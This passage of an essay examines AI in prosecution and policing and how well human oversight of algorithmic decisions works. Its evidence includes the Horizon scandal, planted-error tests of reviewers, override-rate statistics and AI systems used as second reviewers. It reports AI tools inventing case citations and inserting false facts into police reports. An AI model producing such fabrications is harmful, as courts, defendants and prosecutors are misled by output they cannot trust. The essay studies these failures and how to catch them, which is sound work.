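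Pizarro Zúñiga sorts prosecutors' uses of AI by risk. Systems that replace the prosecutor in substantive decisions fall into the prohibited class. Tools that recommend charges, suggest dropping cases or summarise evidence for building a case are high risk, while tools for scheduling and for anonymising documents are low risk. This is stricter than the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, which leave many tools for organising evidence outside the high-risk class. The stricter view makes more sense for charging, because a prosecutor who reads only the summary decides without seeing what the software left out.

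The report is less convincing on transcription, which it groups with functions that do not directly influence the outcome of a case. If software transcribes a suspect's "I didn't know" as "I did know", the transcript could give the prosecutor the evidence of guilty knowledge that the case needs. A transcript of an important interview should get the same scrutiny as a summary.

Pizarro Zúñiga is more sceptical about human oversight than the report's principles suggest. Pizarro Zúñiga writes that caseloads common in the region may make review limited or impractical, and that support staff already make many decisions that the law reserves for prosecutors. A ban on automated charging would change little in an office where someone approves recommendations too quickly to review them properly. The proposed records would at least reveal this practice. They would include the input data, the model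 version, its recommendation, the human review and the final decision.

### Current policies and a case that did not exist

Britain's prosecution services have adopted similar limits. Scotland's service, COPFS (2025), has promised not to use AI to make decisions, but it commits to having qualified staff check AI-assisted output only "where necessary". In England and Wales, *How the CPS will use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) commits the CPS to using AI ethically. One of the CPS's language-model tools, the *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, drafts letters and has no part in decisions. A CPS spokesperson has said that a strict policy keeps AI out of legal decisions and requires people to check the AI's accuracy.

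The spokesperson was responding to a case in which such a check had failed. In October 2025 the CPS decided to charge a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11, and his solicitors asked for a review. A senior prosecutor decided in April 2026 to continue, and a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The written record cited a 2024 appeal judgment, *R v J*, three times. The boy's lawyers received the record in October and found that the judgment did not exist.

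Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Guardian understands the nonexistent case came from an AI summary in an internet search. The High Court did not establish how the error arose. It called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the boy's challenge. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) explains that the judges looked at the legal principles in the record and rejected the criticisms of them. The prosecution could therefore continue.

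That conclusion may be right, but the episode is still worrying. The prosecutor was already reviewing an earlier decision, a more senior prosecutor confirmed the result, and either of them could have looked up the citation in a minute. The policy prevented AI from making the decision, but a citation the AI invented still ended up in the reasons. An outsider caught the mistake, and only because the CPS had disclosed the record.

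In an earlier extradition appeal, a CPS document cited two authorities that did not exist. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, junior counsel repeated them in a second document, and nobody noticed when the court considered whether to allow the appeal. Counsel and the other side found them before the hearing. Law Gazette reported that the CPS blamed human failure to verify the citations rather than the AI that may have produced them. Managers then reviewed 78 of the same lawyer's cases and found no similar problem.

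The more than 2,000 local prosecutors' offices in the United States have no common policy on AI. The federal rules for "high-impact" AI bind the Department of Justice but not county prosecutors, who bring the more typical charges such as burglary and assault. Some local offices have focused on the material they accept from police.

### The Pudong system

In December 2021 the *South China Morning Post* reported that prosecutors in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had built and tested software that could choose a criminal charge from a description of the case with more than 97% accuracy. Its developers trained it on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. It covered eight common offences, including theft, dangerous driving and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that Chinese authorities have used against critics. The researchers thought it could replace prosecutors to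 some extent.

The 97% appears to measure how well the software imitated human prosecutors, based on how often it chose the same charge. If prosecutors had brought charges in all the test cases, a program that always recommended charging would have been right every time about whether to charge, without learning when not to. Officials had also written the case descriptions, so the software would correctly label a clear account of a theft as "theft" even if the detective had accused the wrong man.

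The report did not show that the software had charged anyone without a prosecutor, and no independent evaluation appears to have followed. The Pudong program is therefore evidence only that software could sort written accusations into eight categories in 2021. Today's language models could presumably do that better, but they would still need an account of the facts that someone had checked.

### Police reports drafted by software

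That account usually starts with a police officer. Several companies now sell tools that turn body-camera recordings or an officer's notes into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The prosecutor then receives a report that looks like a witness's own description of events.

In October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that Truleo AI had helped generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released the man. Fenzel explained that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, and so could not determine probable cause (ABC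 News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026).

The smell of alcohol on the driver's breath illustrates his concern. A camera cannot record a smell, so the sentence about it should have come from the trooper. But a language model has probably been trained on many drink-driving reports, and could add a smell of alcohol because such reports usually mention one. Nothing suggests that this happened in Arizona, though Fenzel had no way to tell from the finished report.

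The judge's decision to release the driver did not end the case and does not bind other courts. It also had a downside, as the driver then missed a court date, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026). A short sworn statement in the trooper's own words might have avoided the problem. The police department's rules already require troopers to compare each draft with the camera footage and a supervisor to review the report, but a supervisor who was not at the roadside can't check the smell either.

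Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, every page of a police report must disclose any use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it processed. A defence lawyer can then compare the draft with the final report. If they are identical, the draft may have needed no changes or the officer may not have read it carefully, so the lawyer also needs the recording.

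A reviewer cannot tell from the saved draft what the officer would have remembered without it. Reading a fluent draft before writing their own account may alter an officer's memory, much as a witness may come to remember the face she picked from a line-up as the one she saw. Having officers record their recollection first would reduce this risk but take up some of the time the software is supposed to save. In a randomised trial in New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that an AI drafting tool did not help officers write reports faster.

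In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police chiefs that it would not accept report narratives produced with AI's help. It had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The office left open the possibility of accepting such reports once the technology improved.

Refusing AI-drafted reports protects the prosecutor only if police disclose which reports AI drafted, and it gives officers a reason to keep quiet, whereas California's rule lets them use the tool openly. The errors that matter most are also hard to spot. When a drafting tool in Heber City, Utah, picked up the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog* and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, the error was obvious, but a report that wrongly places an extra officer at the scene is much more plausible.

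Some officers may use the software to make a case look stronger. In Derbyshire, England, police suspended a detective over allegations that he had told a chatbot to produce case papers in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported a criminal investigation and a review of several rape convictions, but no charges had been brought by August. In another case, an officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's sentence but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

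National police leaders have told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including the preparation of court statements. Police.AI, a national centre, is developing tools to prepare and check case files, with a national launch planned for 2027. Police Professional acknowledges that checking every claim against the original evidence would take up some of the hours saved. Officers could limit that work by first checking the facts that would change the charge, such as who was present and what the suspect admitted.

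### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A person at least signs a drafted report, but records from a computer system can reach the prosecutor with no named witness who saw the events, and English law has made them hard to challenge. The worst example is the Post Office scandal, which involved ordinary accounting software that did not learn from data.

The Post Office's Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much money each branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract, to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. In its own prosecutions, the Post Office was the supposed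 victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so no outsider reviewed the decision to charge.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate the software properly and had not disclosed what it knew about the faults. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

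As with the invented bank's flags, false shortfalls can outnumber real thefts even if the software is correct at almost every branch. If ten of 10,000 subpostmasters steal in a given year and bugs create false shortfalls at 20 honest branches, two-thirds of the people with shortfalls are innocent. The relevant question is whether the money went anywhere, which bank records or a sudden change in spending might show.

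Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because proving this for every routine record was burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could count the cash in their tills, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs that might have supplied that evidence.

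The Ministry of Justice consulted from January to April 2025 on changing the presumption. It wanted to separate software-generated evidence from everyday digital material, such as text messages and photographs, so that lawyers would not have to prove that every phone worked. The presumption stayed in place while the ministry considered the replies. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some subpostmasters, and colleagues had earlier proposed a two-step rule. The party relying on a system would first disclose the system's known bugs, error logs and audits. It would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents raised doubts.

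That would have helped the subpostmasters, whose accusers had documents worth disclosing. It would help less with a false face match, which can occur even when the program works as designed. A court would also need to know the program's precision in similar searches, and rules written for Horizon alone would not cover this. In July 2026 appeal judges suggested that police chiefs, the CPS and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases, Law Gazette reported.

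### Software that hides information

Software can also improve a charging decision by withholding information from the prosecutor. *Blind Justice*, by Alex Chohlas-Wood, Joe Nudell and colleagues (2021), describes a program that removes clues to race from police reports. It replaces names with labels such as "Suspect 1" and masks details such as skin colour, hairstyle and neighbourhood. Prosecutors at a large American district attorney's office used the redacted reports to review incoming felony cases.

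The redaction made it hard for human readers to guess a suspect's race from the remaining text, but it did not substantially change how often prosecutors brought charges. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had expected this because they had found little evidence that prosecutors in that office treated similar cases differently by race before the program began. Redaction might have a larger effect in an office with a greater disparity, but this study could not measure that.

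California has required its prosecutors to use race-blind charging since January 2025, with exceptions that can include homicides and hate crimes. A prosecutor first decides whether to charge using a redacted file, then reads the complete file and must record and explain any change of mind. Researchers could use those records to study how often prosecutors reject a case on the redacted file but charge it after reading the full one, and which suspects this affects.

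Blind charging cannot correct choices that the police made earlier. If officers search Black drivers more often, they will find more drugs in those drivers' cars, and that evidence will still support charges after the reports are redacted. Redaction can also hide a mistaken identification, because a prosecutor who sees neither a photograph nor a description of the suspect can't notice that the suspect looks nothing like the man on the shop's camera. The second look, at the full file, is therefore necessary for accuracy as well as for the record. An office could use the same two steps to withhold a risk score until the prosecutor has written down a first opinion.

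### Why a bad charge may survive

An American grand jury decides whether to indict, but it is poorly placed to catch a software error. The jurors need to find only probable cause, and they normally hear from the prosecution alone, without a judge or defence lawyer in the room. Under *Costello v. United States* (1956), an indictment can be based entirely on second-hand evidence. A detective can therefore testify that police "identified" the suspect, and the jurors may never learn that software produced the name.

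In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot dismiss an indictment on the ground that the prosecutor withheld evidence favourable to the suspect from the grand jury. Department of Justice policy requires prosecutors to present substantial evidence of innocence, but they cannot present evidence that nobody looked for, such as an alibi. Grand juries sometimes refuse to indict, as several in Washington did in 2025, and jurors who think a charge is excessive can refuse based on what they hear. In a case like Osorio's, however, they would need a fact that was missing from the file.

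A trial is better at finding such facts, but few cases reach one. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. Suppose an innocent man in jail can go home today if he pleads guilty. If he refuses, he will wait six months in jail for a trial, then face a 20% chance of being convicted and serving five more years. Refusing would mean an average of 18 months in custody, so he may reasonably plead guilty to something he did not do. Nobody would then cross-examine the detective or ask how the software identified him.

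A defendant may also have to decide whether to plead guilty before he knows how weak the case is. Before a plea, US federal prosecutors do not have to disclose material that would only undermine a witness's credibility (*United States v. Ruiz*, 2002). In England, defendants get the largest reduction in sentence, usually a third, for pleading guilty at the first opportunity, when their lawyers may have seen little of the file.

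The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing £36,000 that Horizon showed as missing. The Post Office's investigator had found no evidence of theft. After the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge, she pleaded guilty to false accounting because she was afraid of going to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, more than 13 years after her plea.

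## Designing a review that can overturn the machine

People investigated, charged and sentenced Jo Hamilton, and none of them overturned Horizon's figures. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this kind of failure is normal. He surveyed 41 official texts, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that give people a role when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The texts rarely cite evidence that people can do what the rules require.

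### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks the evidence mostly shows that people cannot tell when to overrule software. They follow it when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. In some experiments, explaining the software's output, a popular remedy, made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The task is also awkward because an agency usually buys software that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

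Green's second objection is that a promise of human review makes bad software acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judges kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes, even though a judge makes the final decision.

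The promise of human review also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief agreed that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

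Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for serious decisions. He would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the program is. It would then test people and software together, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the work. Last, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that bars city departments from using surveillance technology until the council approves it.

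Under this rule, Michigan would have had to show in advance that its examiners could identify honest claimants among those MiDAS flagged. A trial on a few hundred old claims might have exposed the averaged wages before anyone lost a tax refund.

### The replies

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. They give four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A reviewer who meets only some of them may have "pseudo-options", such as a reject button that nobody acts on. The head of Michigan's collections unit did not have even a nominal option to stop a collection.

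Green's criticism covers only human judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a broader kind of oversight that adds a systemic layer and a compliance layer to these checks on single outputs. In the systemic layer, people study many outputs and change the software or the procedure. Robodebt's averaging rule needed this kind of review. The compliance layer enforces legal duties. They measure oversight at every layer by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

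Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, rather than from questions a reviewer can settle by phone, such as whether Colin Marsh sold a van. Green also notes that staff in Allegheny County, who had information of their own, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Both sides want evidence that a review works, but they differ on what to do until that evidence exists. Green would keep the software out of use, which for a bank means letting some stolen money go. A bank could instead limit untested software to short holds, where a mistake does little damage, and wait for good test results before using it to support freezes. Green also objects that even perfect review would make it harder to oppose face recognition as such. Neither this limit nor better review can answer that objection, which concerns whether the police should have the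 technology at all.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system over which she had little control fails. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person protects the system.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another, misleading reading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers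 had ignored weeks of trouble with the filters that started the accident.

A fraud analyst who has two minutes per file is in a similar position. If she approves a freeze that ruins a business, the form carries her name but not that of the manager who set the time limit. On Sterz and colleagues' account, someone who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is not an effective overseer and may not be morally responsible for the harm either. An agency that wants to hold its reviewers responsible therefore has to equip them to prevent harm first.

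People can also blame the AI instead of the analyst. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research in which workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes. It makes little difference to Marsh whether the bank blames the analyst or the program if the person who designed the procedure escapes blame either way. Freeze orders could name that person too, and state the time allowed for the review.

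### What the reviewer sees first

The simplest change is to have the reviewer judge the evidence before she sees the score, so that it cannot influence her initial judgment. An analyst would read Marsh's transactions, record whether they look criminal and how sure she is, and only then learn that the program gave the payment 0.98. Green, though sceptical of oversight in general, considers this promising and cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people worked with algorithms.

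The bank can compare the two recorded opinions with later evidence to check whether seeing the score mostly improves analysts' judgments. If analysts often change their minds after seeing it, and the evidence shows that they were right the first time, the bank should stop showing it to them.

An analyst who cannot see the score still knows that the software flagged the account, because only flagged accounts reach her. The bank could mix in accounts that the software never flagged. Adding one for every twenty flags would create about 545 more files, or 182 hours of work at twenty minutes each. It would also show how often analysts see crime in ordinary accounts.

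A review system can also show the reviewer the evidence against the flag. Without it, she mostly sees the features that made the payment look suspicious, and Green reports that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. A bank's screen might list innocent explanations for a sudden £18,400 payment, such as the sale of a vehicle, and the document that would confirm each one. Explaining the score would show her only why the program flagged the payment.

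Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed investigators at a British law enforcement agency for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*. One complained that existing tools produce many false positives. Another wanted a tool to indicate when its output was uncertain, and a third preferred a slower but more accurate one. They also wanted reports justifying the output, but the experiments Green cites suggest that a good justification might make them less likely to catch a bad match. If the report lists counter-evidence, a reviewer may take an empty list as proof of guilt even when nobody has looked for any.

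The best counter-evidence often lies outside the file. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. They could not have learned from rereading the originals more carefully that the transcriber had never certified them.

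### Reasons for approving as well as rejecting

Requiring written reasons makes a reviewer identify grounds for a decision, but agencies often ask for them only when staff override the software. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. It probably makes tired reviewers more likely to agree with the software, since they can do so with one click instead of writing a paragraph.

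An agency can remove that difference by requiring a written sentence for either decision. For an approval, the sentence should name a fact other than the score, such as a complaint from the company that lost the money. If each sentence took three minutes, the 2,808 approvals at the invented bank would need about 140 extra hours. Staff can paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write it. The agency can also ask for details it can check, such as whom the reviewer phoned and when, which are harder to fake.

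The agency must also act on the same version that the reviewer approved. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected draft still went to the court. If the same mistake happened with a warrant application, a suspect could be arrested because of errors that a detective had already corrected.

### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by using software to project pictures of guns or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

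The practice addresses a known tendency to miss more targets when they are rare, for example when they appear in 2% of images rather than 50%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers then look at fewer objects and more readily answer that nothing is there. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that real threats are too rare for screeners to learn from them how well they are doing, so the planted ones also provide feedback.

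People who review flags have the same problem when the software is very accurate. London's face recognition system produced ten false alerts among about 2,000 in a year. If the police planted 100 more false alerts, the false share would rise from 0.5% to about 5%. At the hypothetical bank, only 8.3% of flags are correct, so analysts may get used to dismissing everything. A fair test would plant both real laundering cases and innocent customers.

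Reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and that this may inflate their accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's forensic laboratory slips realistic mock cases into the normal workflow of six sections, including drugs and fingerprints.

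The errors must also be realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in scientific papers, and the first set was so basic that the models passed easily. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A bank could likewise plant a file in which the customer mentions an invoice that isn't in the file, to see whether the analyst asks for it.

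A good result does not prove that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses 14% of false flags still has about a 5% chance of catching all of twenty planted ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to calibrating an instrument, since an instrument that passes may still be inaccurate in the field, but one that fails cannot be considered accurate. Supervisors must reveal each planted case before anyone acts on it, so that no officer stops a real person because of an invented match.

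### Time, and freedom to reject

Reviewing the invented bank's 10,890 flags takes 3,630 hours at twenty minutes each, but 363 hours at two minutes each. A manager can therefore save 3,267 hours by shortening the review, and every file will still have a reviewer's signature. If the hurried reviewers kept 90% of the correct flags but rejected only 20% of the false ones, precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.2%, compared with 28.8% for the twenty-minute review.

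A caseload limit prevents this only if it includes a rule for the files left over. Suppose the bank has staff for half of the 3,630 hours. It can give every file ten minutes, or give half the files twenty minutes and let the holds on the rest lapse. The second option releases some criminals' money, but it makes the shortage visible and gives the bank a reason to hire staff or improve the software.

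No single daily limit suits every job, since comparing two faces takes seconds and reading a company's accounts may take a day. Planted errors could help set the limit. If analysts catch 80% of planted false flags at 20 files a day and 50% at 40, the bank knows how much larger a share of errors they miss at the faster pace. The length of a shift matters too. Sterz and colleagues warn that some oversight is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, and Langer and colleagues mention that a standard might specify maximum durations for oversight work.

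Even with enough time, a reviewer may approve a freeze to protect herself. If she releases a launderer's money, the victim complains and her manager asks why, whereas an innocent customer whose account she freezes may never learn her name. Suppose that wrongly releasing money would cause her ten times as much trouble as wrongly freezing it. If she applied the earlier formula to her own trouble instead of the harm to society, she would freeze whenever the chance of crime exceeded 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold based on the bank's figures was 66.7%.

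Protecting reviewers from punishment for an honest rejection would narrow that gap. But protecting them from all scrutiny would risk making them complacent. A summary on SERVSIG, a website for researchers who study service industries, describes six experiments with more than 1,300 people, including 160 service workers. The researchers concluded that people became complacent about AI output mainly because they weren't held accountable for checking it. People who knew nobody would look at their work were more likely to accept the output blindly.

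These aims are compatible if managers judge how well analysts check cases rather than how a single case turns out. They would then fault an analyst who approved fifty freezes without a phone call, even if all fifty were correct, but not one who phoned the company, heard a plausible story about a van and released the money, even if the story later proved false.

### What a second reviewer adds

After one review at the invented bank, 810 correct and 1,998 false flags remain. A second reviewer who also keeps 90% of correct flags and rejects 80% of false ones would more than double the precision, if her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. The table shows what happens if she sometimes copies the first answer.

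| Second reviewer | Correct flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 1,998 | 28.8% |
| Fully independent | 729 | 400 | 64.6% |
| Copies the first in one case in ten | 737 | 559 | 56.9% |
| Copies the first in half of the cases | 770 | 1,199 | 39.1% |

If the second reviewer copies the first in half of the cases, the second review loses more than two-thirds of its benefit. Hiding the first reviewer's answer is not enough if the second reviewer receives only files that the first approved, because she can infer the answer. Adding one rejected file for every ten approved ones would make the answer harder to infer. It would take another 94 hours, and would also catch some criminals whom the first reviewer had wrongly released.

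Two reviewers can make the same mistake without copying each other. A competent reviewer has already missed the 1,998 remaining false flags, so they are probably harder than average to spot. If the second reviewer rejected only half of them, precision would reach 42.2%.

Reviewing the 2,808 surviving files takes 936 hours. The bank could have the second reviewer use that time to reread the same records or to gather new facts, for example by phoning the customer and the company that paid him. Gathering new facts seems better because it makes the two reviews more independent.

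### What override rates can and cannot show

Banks may not notice when their reviewers stop catching errors. Crosman (*Another potential AI problem*, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who miss mistakes because the AI is usually right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied this danger in a field experiment with recruiters. The HBS AI Institute, where he works, quotes his warning that people who use a very good AI risk "falling asleep at the wheel".

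Managers often look for this in the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that staff reject. The consultancy Deloitte recommends that banks track it together with the quality of the challenges staff raise. The rate means little on its own. In each of these three invented offices, the software raises 10,000 flags and staff reject 500, an override rate of 5%.

| Flags from the software | What staff reject | Result |
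|---|---|---|
| 9,500 correct, 500 false | All 500 false flags | Every remaining flag is correct |
| 830 correct, 9,170 false | 500 flags at random | About 8,700 false flags remain |
| 9,990 correct, 10 false | 500 correct flags | 500 criminals go free and all ten false flags remain |

A low override rate therefore does not prove that the software or the review is good, and a falling rate may mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped challenging it. An agency should not set a minimum rate either. Green objects to guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight. He thinks officials who constantly need to overrule a program should repair it or stop using it. In the last office in the table, a minimum rate would only lead to the release of more criminals.

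Telling the offices apart requires finding out which decisions were right, by auditing approvals as well as overrides. Agencies tend to hear about only one kind of mistake. Karanicolas points out that a defendant who reoffends after release reveals an error, while one whom a court wrongly detains has no chance to show that he would have behaved. Freezing an account has the same effect, because the owner has no chance to show that he would have used the money lawfully.

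Auditing random samples corrects for this. At the invented bank after one review, a sample of 100 approved freezes would contain about 71 mistakes, and a sample of 100 rejected freezes about one. The bank would quickly find innocent customers whose accounts it had frozen, but would need to audit about 900 rejected freezes to find ten missed criminals. The auditor has to seek new evidence, or she would repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for AI-generated research, including what kind of review each output received and how long a defect took to surface, which for a mistaken freeze is how long an innocent owner waits.

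### Testing the review before relying on it

Langer and colleagues contrasted checklists with experiments as ways to test compliance with Article 14, and they also suggest combining the two. An auditor would start with the checklist and call for an experiment where the answers are unclear. The researchers see a particular risk in audits done afterwards, because an organisation can then describe whatever it did as the best possible option.

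An agency can avoid that by setting the pass mark first. It would then test its own reviewers on cases with known answers, at their normal pace and with their normal screens, and measure the share of false flags they reject and the share of correct flags they keep. Comparing groups with different screens would show which design works best. Hopkins similarly asks for evidence that reviewers catch realistic failures under their working conditions.

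Langer and colleagues worry about the expense, which is a fair concern for a small firm that would have to hire psychologists. But the reviewing itself need not take long. About 250 false flags are enough to estimate a rejection rate of 80% to within five percentage points. Reviewing them at twenty minutes each takes 83 hours, or 2.3% of the time the bank spends on its real flags. Preparing convincing cases would take longer, though several banks could share them. It is harder to decide how often to repeat the test, since new software or new staff can make an old result unreliable.

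### A second AI as the reviewer

A bank could avoid most of the staffing problem by having a second AI system check the first, and a program does not get bored. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the errors that different language models caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated", so several models together found more errors than a single model did. The test could not rule out that some kinds of error escape all of them. It also did not count false alarms, which matter a great deal if each one sends a case back to a person.

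A second AI check is limited by the blind spots it shares with the first. Suppose that for half of the 1,998 false flags left after one human review, the decisive fact is missing from the bank's records, as Marsh's van is. A second AI that reads only those records cannot clear these flags, and adding more models with the same records would not help. Even if the second AI removed every other false flag and kept every correct one, 999 false flags would remain beside 810 correct ones, a precision of 44.8%.

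*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI-generated text, where checks by several models reduce errors but do not eliminate them. Its examples show that people miss errors too. In one American case, neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in its order. AI agents carry out a series of steps on their own, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch their errors from the final output alone. If an agent searched the wrong customer's records on its third step, its report might still read well, so a reviewer needs to see the steps.

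An AI reviewer is at least easy to test. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model checks another model's financial summaries. Some summaries contain a single wrong figure, such as one with transposed digits or one from another company. The reviewer can look up the original accounts only one line at a time, so the experimenters can count its checks. A bank could similarly record which documents its human analysts open before they approve a freeze.

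A second AI seems most useful for work that leads to new evidence, such as searching public registers for a vehicle sale or listing the calls nobody has made. If it disagrees with the first program, the file should go to a person with time to investigate. Agreement between the two programs does not count as human involvement under British or European law.
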